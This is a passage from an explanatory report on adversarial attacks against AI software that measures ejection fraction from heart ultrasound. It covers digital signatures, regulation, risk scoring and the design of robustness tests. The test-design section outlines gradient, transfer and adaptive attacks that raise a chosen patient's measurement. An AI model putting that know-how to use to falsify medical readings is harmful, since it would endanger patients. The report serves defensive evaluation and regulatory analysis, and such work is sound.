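The DICOM standard allows a scanner to attach a digital signature to an image file. The scanner computes a short code from the pixels and other chosen parts of the file, then encrypts the code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can decrypt the code and compare it with one recomputed from the file. If someone has changed even one pixel by one grey level, the codes won't match.

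A digital signature proves that the signed parts of a file have not changed since the key holder signed them. Unlike any check on the outline, it detects subtle changes as reliably as obvious ones, regardless of the attack method or the labelling network. The DICOM standard provides for signatures by the machine that made the image and by a person who approved it.

Signatures would be particularly useful in a drug trial. If the hospital's scanner signs each image and the laboratory that measures EF checks the signatures, the company running the trial can't alter the scans unnoticed on the way. Signatures would do less to stop a dishonest hospital, because it controls the scanner.

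A signature can't show that the image was accurate to begin with. If a sonographer tilts the probe or changes the settings, or if someone has tampered with the scanner's software, the machine will still sign the misleading image. A stolen key would let an attacker sign altered files. Signatures also help only if the receiving software checks them and refuses unsigned files, since otherwise an attacker could remove the signature.

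Hospitals appear to use these signatures rarely, although there seems to be no public count. One obstacle is that hospitals have good reasons to change files. Correcting a misspelt name invalidates a signature that covers the name, and some kinds of compression change the pixels, which invalidates a signature that covers the image. Ultrasound machines often print the patient's name on the image, so a hospital that blacks it out before sharing the scan also breaks the signature. The hospital would then have to sign the new version, and recipients would have to trust whoever edited it instead of the scanner. Another obstacle is that some old scanners can't sign files, so an archive that refused unsigned files would have to refuse everything from those scanners.

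The table sets each defence against the point in the labelling chain where it would act.

| Point in the chain | Defence | Evidence | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the image | Training on varied scanner settings | Suggested by Byra and colleagues, apparently untested | A badly held probe |
| Sending and storing the image | Digital signature | Follows from the mathematics; apparently little used | Changes before signing; stolen keys |
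| View label | Adversarial training | No published test on heart views | Larger or different kinds of change |
| View label | Comparison with the chambers found in the clip | Apparently untested | A clip altered to fool both steps |
| Structure label | Adversarial training | More robust outlines of the left atrium on MRI (Daza and colleagues) | Larger changes; possibly small border shifts |
| Structure label | Denoising or averaging several copies | 28% to 36% of the lost score recovered against one thyroid attack (Dietrich and McShannon) | Most of the damage from the phase attack |
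| Structure label | Certification | Certified Dice of 0.87 to 0.93 for the heart on chest X-rays (Laousy and colleagues) | Changes above a very small limit; ordinary mistakes |
| Measurement | Anatomical rules; comparison of frames, views and earlier scans | Apparently untested against attacks | Errors within ordinary variation |
| Measurement | Second network of a different design | Indirect, from attacks that transferred poorly | Attacks that transfer; small errors |
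| Report | Rerunning the software on the archived scan | Follows from how the software works | A scan altered before it reached the archive |

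## What do regulators and standards require about adversarial inputs?

Among the main device rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Act is the only binding law that mentions adversarial examples. Its duties for medical devices reportedly start on 2 August 2028. US law requires manufacturers to secure connected devices but doesn't mention AI, and the US regulator mentions the threat only in a draft. None of these texts specifies how large a perturbation to test against or what score a device must reach, so manufacturers have to decide how much resistance is enough.

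### The American duty to secure connected devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical devices before companies can sell them in the United States. Since 29 March 2023, a company applying to sell a "cyber device" has had to show that the device is secure. *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a provision of the U.S. Code usually called section 524B, defines a cyber device as one that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA counts a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet. Almost any program that receives heart scans over a hospital network would qualify as a cyber device.

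The company must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and fix critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The section doesn't mention altered inputs, but it lets the government add requirements by regulation, so adversarial testing could become compulsory without a new act of Congress.

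The duty applies when a company files an application. A program that the FDA cleared before March 2023 can stay on sale without meeting it if the program hasn't needed a new application since.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final but non-binding guidance that sets out the evidence the agency would like to see. The FDA issued it in February to replace a June 2025 version, and DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the revision as the kind the agency uses for minor changes and clarifications. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) still advises companies to check their practices against the guidance, which is sensible because the FDA decides on their applications.

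The guidance deals well with the route an altered scan would take. The FDA recommends threat modelling, in which the manufacturer works out who could attack the device, how, and what would stop them. It suggests that manufacturers assume, for example, that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay data on it. It also wants devices to protect data integrity, and it lists medical imaging systems among the connections to consider. A manufacturer that followed this advice would have to explain what stops someone from altering a heart scan between the scanner and the software.

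It covers the network that labels the scan much less well. The recommended tests include trying malformed and unexpected inputs, fuzz testing (feeding the software many random or faulty inputs) and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. But an adversarial scan is a valid file that shows a real heart and opens normally, so it is not a malformed input.

Random testing would almost never find an adversarial example either. In the earlier toy classifier, random changes of 0.01 per pixel would flip the label only if their combined effect were nearly 180 times its typical size. An attacker who uses the gradient finds one straight away. Penetration testers could try a gradient attack, and the guidance also asks for tests of deliberate abuse, but its list of tests does not include adversarial examples.

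The FDA's guidance could also mislead manufacturers about changes to devices they already sell. The FDA asks for less security evidence if a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and its examples include a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Retraining a network on new heart scans seems to fit that description, yet it can make the network much easier or harder to fool. The example makes sense for ordinary software, where attackers get in through connections and coding errors, but adversarial attacks exploit a network's weights, which retraining changes.

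The FDA's advice on known software faults fits adversarial examples better. A fault that users encounter only occasionally may be acceptable as a safety risk, but the manufacturer should reassess it as a security risk because an attacker could look for it and trigger it continuously. Similarly, a network that draws the ventricle too small on one scan in a hundred may be good enough for a clinic, but an attacker can try to produce that error on any scan.

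### The draft that names the threat

The FDA's most specific text on AI is its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) lists the threats in the draft. One is model evasion, which is crafting inputs to deceive a model and includes adversarial examples. Another is model theft, which could give an attacker the weights for a white-box attack. The others are data poisoning, data leakage, overfitting, deliberately introduced bias, and performance drift.

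According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the draft asks manufacturers of cyber devices to address these risks in their applications. Hunton adds that they should submit the details and plan how to manage the risks. FDA reviewers therefore have a reason to ask about evasion, but a manufacturer could satisfy the draft by describing the threat and listing controls, without testing an attack on the finished network.

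The draft still doesn't apply, and in July 2026 it still had the FDA's label "Not for implementation". The agency had planned to finish it in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, but put it on the lower-priority "B-list" of documents that, according to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, it will publish "as resources permit". There appears to be no final version. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a separate discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. Most networks that label heart scans are not generative, so that paper is unlikely to fill the gap.

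AAMI, an American association that writes medical device standards, offers manufacturers voluntary guidance in CR515:2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the document gives detailed guidance on threat modelling for devices that use machine learning.

### What European law adds

Two EU laws apply to heart-labelling software, and one of them, the Medical Device Regulation, already binds manufacturers. It requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including in risk management and information security. They must also specify the IT security measures the software needs to run as intended, such as protection against unauthorised access. The regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples. A manufacturer could argue that testing against them is not yet part of the state of the art, although researchers have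 published such attacks on medical images for years.

The AI Act is more specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, data poisoning, model poisoning and other attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. Software that estimates EF to help diagnose heart failure would normally count as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale.

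The words "where appropriate" in Article 15 give manufacturers wide discretion. A manufacturer might decide that a password-protected archive is enough, or that the network itself needs adversarial training. It must document its tests and security measures, and tell users what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested. A hospital could therefore at least ask which attacks the tests included.

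Article 15 also requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change what it does. That phrase fits a hacker better than a hospital's own sonographer or a company that submits scans from its own drug trial. The separate requirement about adversarial examples doesn't depend on who carries out the attack, so it probably covers insiders too, though a regulator or court may have to decide.

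The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the EU's national device regulators, said in its June 2025 guidance, MDCG 2025-6, that the two laws apply side by side. A manufacturer can put the evidence for both in one set of technical documents. The guidance isn't binding, and it sets no adversarial test of its own.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amendment in July 2026 reportedly postponed them by a year. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices. If legislators adopt that proposal, Article 15 will affect heart software only as far as the Commission adds its requirements to device law.

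### The United Kingdom and the international standards

The United Kingdom's main device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, is older than modern neural networks and doesn't mention attacks on them. The regulator, the MHRA, included device security in its programme for reforming the rules on software and AI. In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include good security practice, but only in general terms, and they aren't binding.

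The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, can't make law, but it published similar principles in 2025. Its main cybersecurity guidance dates from March 2020, and the FDA says its own recommendations generally agree with that guidance or go further.

Standards are voluntary, but regulators often accept them as evidence. IEC 81001-5-1 describes how to build health software securely, and the FDA names it as one framework a manufacturer could use. It covers threat modelling and security testing for software in general, so it does not explain how to test a neural network against adversarial inputs.

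The first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, from 2021, surveys statistical tests, formal proofs and trials in realistic conditions. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which try to prove that a network's output stays stable for every input within a stated range. Laousy and colleagues' certified outlines on chest X-rays offer a related guarantee, though it rests partly on random sampling. The series explains how to measure robustness but doesn't specify how robust a network used on heart scans must be.

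| Text | Does it bind? | Adversarial inputs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Yes | Not mentioned | Component list, plan for vulnerabilities, security processes |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | No | Not among the listed tests | Threat model, security risk assessment, test reports |
| FDA draft on AI devices, January 2025 | No | Named as model evasion | Details of AI threats and plans to manage them |
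| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Yes | Not mentioned | State-of-the-art development, including information security |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Yes, for devices reportedly from August 2028 | Named | Documented tests and measures "where appropriate" |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 (UK) | Yes | Not mentioned | General evidence of safety and performance |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | No | Covered only by general security testing | Threat model and security tests |
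| ISO/IEC 24029 series | No | Small changes to inputs are its subject | Statistical tests, proofs or trials |

### One altered scan in a risk analysis

Device makers manage risk using the standard ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer lists the hazards, works out how each could hurt someone, estimates the risk, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds control measures where it isn't. The standard's scope includes data security. In 2023, the British and American standards bodies published a companion guide for machine learning, BS/AAMI 34971, which discusses hazards such as biased training data and users who trust the software too much.

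Software that outlines the left ventricle in ultrasound clips and reports the EF might report 40% for the patient described earlier, whose EF is actually 30%.

| Step | In this case |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A wrong measurement |
| Sequence of events | Someone alters the clip, the software draws the contracted ventricle too small, and the cardiologist accepts the outline |
| Hazardous situation | The report gives an EF of 40% for a patient whose EF is 30% |
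| Harm | The doctor doesn't offer a defibrillator, and the patient dies suddenly |
| Control measure | The software refuses any clip without a valid digital signature |

In the guidance published with ISO 14971, the probability of harm is the product of P₁, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P₂, the probability that it then leads to harm.

The calculation works for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the manufacturer's tests show that the software overestimates EF by ten points in 1% of patients with a weak heart, and that cardiologists miss half of these errors, so P₁ is 0.5%. Judging by the trial figures, there would be one or two extra sudden deaths a year for every 100 patients wrongly refused a defibrillator. Only about one in twelve eligible patients got a defibrillator even without such an error, so P₂ is roughly one in a thousand. The probability of harm in the first year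 is therefore about five in a million for each patient with a weak heart. The manufacturer can compare that with its limit for acceptable risk, and recheck the 1% figure once hospitals are using the software.

An altered scan leads to the same report and the same harm, so P₂ doesn't change. Estimating P₁ now also requires knowing how often someone alters a scan.

### The missing probability

A manufacturer might try to estimate that number from the lack of confirmed attacks. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The United States performs about 30 million echocardiograms a year, so one year without a confirmed attack would put the rate below one in ten million per echocardiogram. Many manufacturers would consider that low enough to end the analysis.

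That figure assumes that every scan went through software worth attacking and that someone would have noticed every attack. If software measured only 1% of the scans and hospitals would notice only one attack in a hundred, the number of useful trials would fall from 30 million to 3,000. Both percentages are guesses, and together they would raise the limit by a factor of 10,000, to one in a thousand.

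Better records would not fully solve the problem, because attacks aren't independent events. If a drug company altered the scans in its own trial, the attack rate would be 100% for one group of patients and zero for everyone else, and a national average would describe neither. Attackers also adapt, so the rate can rise quickly with no change to the device if someone publishes the product's weights or the first fraud succeeds. Unlike a part that wears out, an attacker can choose when to do the most damage, for example by targeting a patient just below a treatment cut-off.

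The FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling, so it recommends a security risk assessment alongside the safety assessment under ISO 14971. Two AAMI documents, TIR57 and SW96, describe how to connect the two assessments.

When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and base its decision on them. This avoids inventing a probability, but it gives little help in deciding what to fix first. The worst consequence of many attacks on a heart device is death, so a severity rating alone would give the same score to a flaw that any visitor could exploit and one that takes a stolen key and a month's work.

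### What exploitability measures

Manufacturers assess how easy an attack would be, known as exploitability, because they can judge this by studying the device, without predicting what anyone will do. The FDA's guidance on devices already in use covers separate assessments of exploitability and severity. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, manufacturers then combine the two ratings in a matrix to determine whether the risk is controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled (unacceptable).

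A common way to rate exploitability is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its version 3.1 multiplies four numbers:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV (attack vector) has a higher value when the attacker can work from further away, AC (attack complexity) when the attack needs little preparation, PR (privileges required) when the attacker needs fewer access rights, and UI (user interaction) when no one else has to act. The highest possible score is 3.9.

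The ratings below are illustrative. They assume that the software analyses every clip automatically, so UI is always 0.85.

| Situation | AV | AC | PR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker on the hospital's local network with an ordinary account, weights secret | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| Same attacker, weights public | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2.1 |
| Software refuses unsigned clips, so the attacker has to tamper with the scanner itself, weights secret | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.2 |

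The manufacturer can influence the score. Publishing the weights nearly doubles it, and checking signatures cuts it by more than 80%. Neither result depends on an estimate of how many people want to alter a heart scan.

But a CVSS score doesn't fully capture what matters in an attack on an outline. CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity, so it can't distinguish an attack that causes some error from the much harder task of raising ejection fraction by ten points in a chosen patient. It also gives a low rating to any attack that requires physical access. That is reasonable for intruders, but it underrates the risk from hospital staff, who handle the scanner every day and have the most opportunity to mislead the software.

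Deciding which risks are acceptable also takes judgement. According to RegDesk, the FDA offers an example matrix and recognises that some cases are hard to decide. When the possible harm is death, a manufacturer would probably need a low exploitability rating to call the risk controlled. Before sale, the FDA lets the manufacturer either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. The FDA warns that exploitability tends to rise over that time. This is very likely for a neural network, because attack methods improve and stolen weights stay useful for as long as the product uses them.

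US law (section 524B) also requires a quick fix for critical vulnerabilities that could cause an uncontrolled risk. Programmers can often fix a coding error completely, but adversarial training only makes a network harder to fool. When a device already on sale can't be fully fixed, the FDA suggests compensating controls, which limit the damage by other means and could include the signature check.

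ISO 14971 ranks safe design first among control measures, followed by protective measures, then warnings and training. Calculating EF from an outline that the cardiologist can see and correct counts as safe design. The signature check is a protective measure. A warning in the manual to watch for altered scans is the weakest option, since nobody can see the alteration. The manufacturer then has to confirm that the control is in the software and works, and assess the remaining risks, such as a stolen signing key.

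The manufacturer must also look for new risks that the control creates. If a routine correction breaks the signature, the software will reject a genuine scan, and a patient with a failing heart might wait longer for a diagnosis. The manufacturer can estimate how often such delays would occur much more easily than how often attacks would.

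## What do manufacturers and hospitals test in practice?

Manufacturers mainly test how accurately their heart software reads ordinary scans. The public FDA summaries of four products list no tests that use a deliberately altered scan. These summaries leave out most of what a company submits, so a company could have run such a test without the public knowing. The test would not be hard to run, since the manufacturer already has the network's weights.

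### What the public summaries report

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes AutoEF, a program that finds clips of three standard views, scores their quality and estimates EF from the best ones. Its manufacturer, Caption Health, tested it on 186 examinations from three American centres, comparing its estimates with the EF that cardiologists had measured by the standard two-view method. More than 97% of the view labels the software assigned were correct.

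Its EF estimates had a typical (root mean square) error of 7.2 points. The FDA reports evidence that the errors follow a normal distribution. If they do, about one patient in six gets an EF more than 10 points from the cardiologist's. The company's target was an error below 9.2 points, and software that only just met it would be off by more than 10 points in over a quarter of patients.

The table compares AutoEF with three other products. Two of the summaries come from Innolitics, which republishes FDA documents. *Clarius Ejection Fraction AI* (2026) covers software built into the app for Clarius's ultrasound scanners, and *Us2.v2* (2024) covers a program that takes dozens of heart measurements. The fourth product, GE HealthCare's AutoAS, looks for moderate or severe aortic stenosis. The FDA (2026) cleared it in March. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement between readings and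 equals 1 when they match perfectly.

| Product | Accuracy | Image quality | Subgroups | Cybersecurity | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoEF | EF error of 7.2 points | Scores clips and warns if none is good enough | EF, body mass index, sex, centre, scanner | Listed without details | Not among the listed tests |
| Clarius | ICC of 0.78 with the experts' average EF | Test left out poor images | Scanner model; no data on age, sex or diagnosis | Controls on unauthorised access and changes | None mentioned |
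| AutoAS | AUC of 0.93 | Rejects unsuitable views; gives a confidence score | Age, body mass index, sex, site, scanner manufacturer | Listed without details | Not among the listed tests |
| Us2.v2 | ICC of 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the measurement | Filters out poor images | No separate results; scanners from eight manufacturers | Protection of patient data | None mentioned |

Clarius's result looks better than it is. The software scored 0.78 for agreement with the average of three experts, while pairs of experts scored only 0.54 to 0.67 for agreement with each other. These scores are not directly comparable, because an average is steadier than any one expert's reading. Clarius also excluded patients for whom the software produced no measurement. If a tester used the same rule for altered scans, the results would omit any attack that made the software fail completely.

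In the Us2.v2 tests, agreement was 0.98 on the peak speed of blood through the aortic valve but only 0.78 on the diameter of the outflow tract. The valve-area equation squares that diameter. The manufacturer also warns that unsuitable scanner settings, such as gain or depth, may make the software less accurate. The summary includes no results for unsuitable settings, although Byra and colleagues showed on liver scans that an attacker can exploit such settings.

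Even without an attack, AutoAS missed about a quarter of the patients with moderate or severe stenosis. The share of these patients it detected ranged from 70% to 88% between groups of sites, although the summary describes its performance as consistent across subgroups. The 88% figure comes from only 25 patients with the disease, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Summaries of MRI products report similar measures. Innolitics' *TeraRecon Cardiac.Chambers.MR (1.0.0)* reports Dice scores on moving images of 0.90 for the left ventricle's cavity and 0.84 for the right's. For another product, AI4CMR, Innolitics reports that agreement with experts on ejection fraction was 0.96 for the left ventricle and 0.81 for the right.

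All these documents are much shorter than the files that manufacturers submit. According to Innolitics' *EchoGo Pro*, the FDA's rules for that heart product require the manufacturer to document its system tests, pass criteria, results and cybersecurity. GE named EchoGo Pro as the existing product most like AutoAS, but the public list of AutoAS's software documents mentions cybersecurity in a single word, without details. A company that had found a way to fool its own network would also have good reason not to publish it.

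### What happens when the software changes?

The FDA approved a change control plan for AutoEF that lets the company make certain changes, such as training the network on more data, without a new application. The main criteria for releasing a new version cover view labels, clip quality and EF error, but not resistance to altered scans, which retraining can change. According to the summary, there are other criteria too.

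Clarius has a similar plan that allows it to retrain the network and modify part of its architecture. The plan lists overfitting and unintended bias as risks of those changes. The FDA (2024) authorised no such plan for Us2.v2.

Clarius's paperwork also suggests that new security advice takes time to reach products. The FDA issued a new edition of its cybersecurity guidance in June 2025 and received Clarius's application that November. The company's summary cites the previous edition, from September 2023 (FDA, 2026).

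### Simulated bad images

Developers of research models sometimes test them on artificially degraded images. Munim and colleagues did this for EchoJEPA and several other models, using the Stanford ultrasound videos. One test imitated the way tissue absorbs sound, by darkening the image gradually towards the bottom:

I′(x, y) = I(x, y) · max(0, 1 − α · y / H)

Here, I is the original brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, I′ is the new brightness, H is the height of the image, and α is the strength, set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At the highest strength, the bottom row loses 70% of its brightness. The other test added a dark vertical band, like the shadow behind a rib, at a random position. The centre of the band was completely black.

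EchoJEPA's average EF error rose from 3.97 points to at most 4.17, while EchoPrime's rose from 4.87 to up to 5.91. Averaged over the six settings, the increases were 2.3% for EchoJEPA and 16.8% for EchoPrime. The paper's abstract reports a 17% increase for "competitors", but that figure applies only to EchoPrime. PanEcho's error rose by 3.7%.

Percentage increases can also make a poor model look robust. The error of EchoMAE-L, which the researchers trained for comparison, rose by only 0.5%, but it was already 8.5 points on the original videos.

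These changes are much larger than adversarial ones, but nobody chose them to cause the most harm. Munim and colleagues fixed the strengths in advance and placed the shadow at random. An adversarial version would try many positions for each patient and keep the one that raised EF most. A network that resisted the worst shadow might still fail against PGD. Average error also can't show whether a few patients' EFs moved by 15 points.

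Munim and colleagues argue that earlier robustness tests, including adversarial ones, missed the faults specific to ultrasound. They don't present their own experiment as a security test. Their argument is a good reason to run both ultrasound-specific and adversarial tests, and other researchers could run the adversarial ones on the smaller EchoJEPA model, whose weights are public.

### Outside testers and hospitals

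Manufacturers and hospitals can hire a company to attack a network for them. One such company, Advai, describes its approach in *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study on the UK government's website. Its testers run a system on adversarial inputs and on images with natural problems, such as rotation or fog, then use the failures to define the limits within which the system is reliable. For a heart product, one limit could be the smallest pixel change that moves an EF by 5 points.

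The case study is Advai's own account and gives no figures or medical example. The company calls adversarial testing the "gold standard", but acknowledges that it can't cover every situation and that experts have to repeat it as threats change. The client still has to decide which failures are acceptable.

Guidance for hospitals focuses more on keeping intruders out. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published cybersecurity guidelines for radiology staff and archive administrators in 2025. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports on a talk by four of the guidelines' authors. The safeguards it describes include physical and technical controls, continuous monitoring and regular staff training. These would also make it harder to alter a scan, since most attackers first need access to the file.

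Reza Forghani, one of the four, warned that AI systems can affect how a scanner reconstructs an image and can add or remove artefacts, which may distract radiologists. His concern is more that AI may produce misleading images than that it may be attacked. Another author, Po-Hao Chen, said that attacks on radiology departments had increased exponentially since 2000, but that no published data exist on successful ones. Without data, the claimed increase is hard to check.

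Hospitals can also run an acceptance test, which checks a new product before doctors use it on patients. For example, a hospital could run the software on 200 of its own past scans and compare the results with its cardiologists' EFs. AutoEF's typical error is 7.2 points, so chance would typically shift the average difference across 200 scans by only about half a point. The test would therefore detect a consistent 2-point overestimate, but it wouldn't show whether an attacker could change one patient's result.

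For regular quality control, the hospital could rerun a fixed set of scans every month. According to Innolitics, EchoGo Core, an earlier product from the maker of EchoGo Pro, showed no variation in repeatability tests. Software like that should give the same EF for the same file, so any difference would mean that the program or the file had changed. Rerunning the scans would expose tampering with the software, but not with a new patient's scan.

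A third check would imitate Byra and colleagues' attack. A sonographer could record a volunteer's heart several times, with slightly different scanner settings, and see how much the EF changed. The hospital wouldn't need the network's weights, and the result would be useful even if nobody attacked the software.

### Why robustness scores can mislead

A weak attack can make an unprotected network look safe. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 papers on attacks against networks that read chest X-rays. Each paper used only one collection of X-rays, and nine tested only one network design. Only five considered an attacker with less than full access to the network. Most used potentially strong attack methods but ran them with few steps and small budgets.

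Ghamizi and colleagues then attacked several networks, using PGD with a budget of 1/255. When the attack had full access to the network, one trained on the public NIH collection got the top finding right for 13.8% of X-rays, and one trained on another collection, CheXpert, did so for 1.6%. When the researchers compared the top three findings instead, a network trained on a third collection, PadChest, scored best, at 34.9%. A developer could therefore make a product look better or worse by choosing the measure.

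Some of Ghamizi and colleagues' results show how hard such tests are to run well. In one test, the share of correct top findings rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the attack's budget grew. The best possible attack can't become weaker with a larger budget, because it allows every change that a smaller one does. The researchers suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger range of changes.

Attacks computed on one network also did about as much damage to the other networks as attacks computed from those networks' own weights. This is surprising, because Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks lost strength when the networks had different training data. One possible explanation is that some of the networks rarely got the top finding right even without an attack. Checking this would require scores for unaltered X-rays, which the results tables don't include.

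Ghamizi and colleagues also argue that a test should reflect how harmful each error is. They treated a wrong finding as riskier if it rarely occurs with the patient's most likely finding, then aimed an attack at those riskier findings. This lowered the NIH network's score from 13.8% to about 3%. The drop suggests that their original attack, which was designed only to cause some error, was not the worst case.

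### A sound test for heart software

For software that labels views, outlines the left ventricle and reports EF, the tester should first describe the attacker. One realistic attacker can alter a clip on its way to the software and wants a particular patient's EF to read at least 10 points too high without a cardiologist noticing the change.

The tester then needs patients whose treatment the attack could change. Of the 186 patients in the AutoEF study, 73 had an EF above 53%, and a 10-point rise would rarely affect their treatment. A better group for testing this attack would be 300 patients with EFs of 25% to 35%, from hospitals that supplied no training data.

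| Part of the test | What the tester does | Mistake it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Runs the original scans, then adds random noise of the same size as the attack | Blaming the attack for ordinary errors |
| Budgets | Allows changes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels out of 255, and saves each altered clip in the usual file format | Counting changes that disappear when the file is saved |
| White-box worst case | Uses the real weights, several starting points and enough steps that adding more does no further damage | Mistaking a weak attack for a robust network |
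| Whole chain | Attacks the view label, quality check, outline and EF together | Counting attacks that the quality check would stop |
| Transfer attack | Computes changes on public heart models and applies them to the product | Assuming that secret weights give enough protection |
| Adaptive attack | Designs the attack to get past any denoising or detector in the product | Trusting a defence that works only against attackers who don't know about it |
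| Visibility | Mixes altered and original clips and asks sonographers to pick out the altered ones | Counting changes that staff would notice |

The attack should aim directly at the clinical result. Instead of trying to make as many pixels as possible wrong, the tester can search for the change that raises EF most:

choose δ to maximise EF(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original clip, δ is the change and ε is the budget. The tester should add a penalty for outlines that jump between frames, since a cardiologist might notice the jumps. A second run should minimise EF, because a falsely low value can also lead to the wrong treatment.

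The main result should be the share of patients whose EF crosses a treatment cut-off, with and without the attack. Suppose every patient in a group has a true EF of 30% and the software has AutoEF's typical error of 7.2 points. If the errors are normal and average zero, about 24% of these patients will read above the 35% limit for a defibrillator without any attack. An attack that added 10 points to every reading would raise that share to about 76%. Reporting only the 76% would exaggerate the attack's effect, since it includes patients who would have crossed the limit anyway. The increase in average error would not show how many patients were affected in this way.

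The sample size matters too. If the attack moved none of the 300 patients across the cut-off, the true share of patients it would move is probably below 1%. But that limit applies only to the attack tested, and a better attack might still work.

### Should approval depend on the worst case?

Worst-case testing has critics. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that it may not represent how doctors really use medical networks. They prefer probabilistic robustness, the chance that a label stays correct when the image changes at random:

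R(x, γ) = P[f(x + δ) = y], with the size of δ at most γ

Here f is the network, x the image, y the correct label and γ the largest change allowed. Worst-case testing checks whether any change up to γ can cause an error. Probabilistic robustness measures how often random changes within that limit cause one, so the result depends on which changes the tester considers likely.

In one experiment, a network that sorted images of colon tissue slides into nine classes was right 90.7% of the time on the original images. Its accuracy fell to 66% when the images were out of focus and 40% with motion blur. A larger network was more accurate on the original images but was right only 41% of the time with motion blur. Tests like this can find faults that would affect patients every day.

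Tests that use random changes can't show that a network is safe from an attacker, who doesn't choose changes at random. The toy classifier described earlier would score almost 100% for probabilistic robustness on its scan, even though an attacker could flip its label with changes of the same size.

Supporters of a worst-case requirement can also point out that testing can show a regulator how much damage an altered scan could do, even though nobody can estimate how often someone will alter one. The testing may also help find ordinary errors. Advai says that methods for finding adversarial weaknesses often reveal natural ones, and in Joel and colleagues' tests, the network made most of its ordinary mistakes on the MRI scans that were easiest to attack.

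The main argument against a pass mark is that probably no current product would meet a demanding one. PGD defeated all six networks that Malik and colleagues tested on heart MRI. Under such a pass mark, manufacturers would have to either use adversarial training, which can make a network less accurate for everyone, or take useful software off the market because of an attack that nobody has confirmed in a hospital. Ghamizi and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to assume an attacker has a particular hospital's model and data. If the test fixed the budget and attack method, manufacturers could also train their networks to pass that one test.

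These objections are strong against a pass mark but much weaker against a requirement to run the test and publish the result. Hospitals could use the published share of patients whose measurements crossed a cut-off to see which products most need protection, such as signed files or a second measurement by hand. Publishing that share would not reveal how to carry out the attack. Regulators could then base any later pass mark on the whole system, including those protections, instead of on the network alone.
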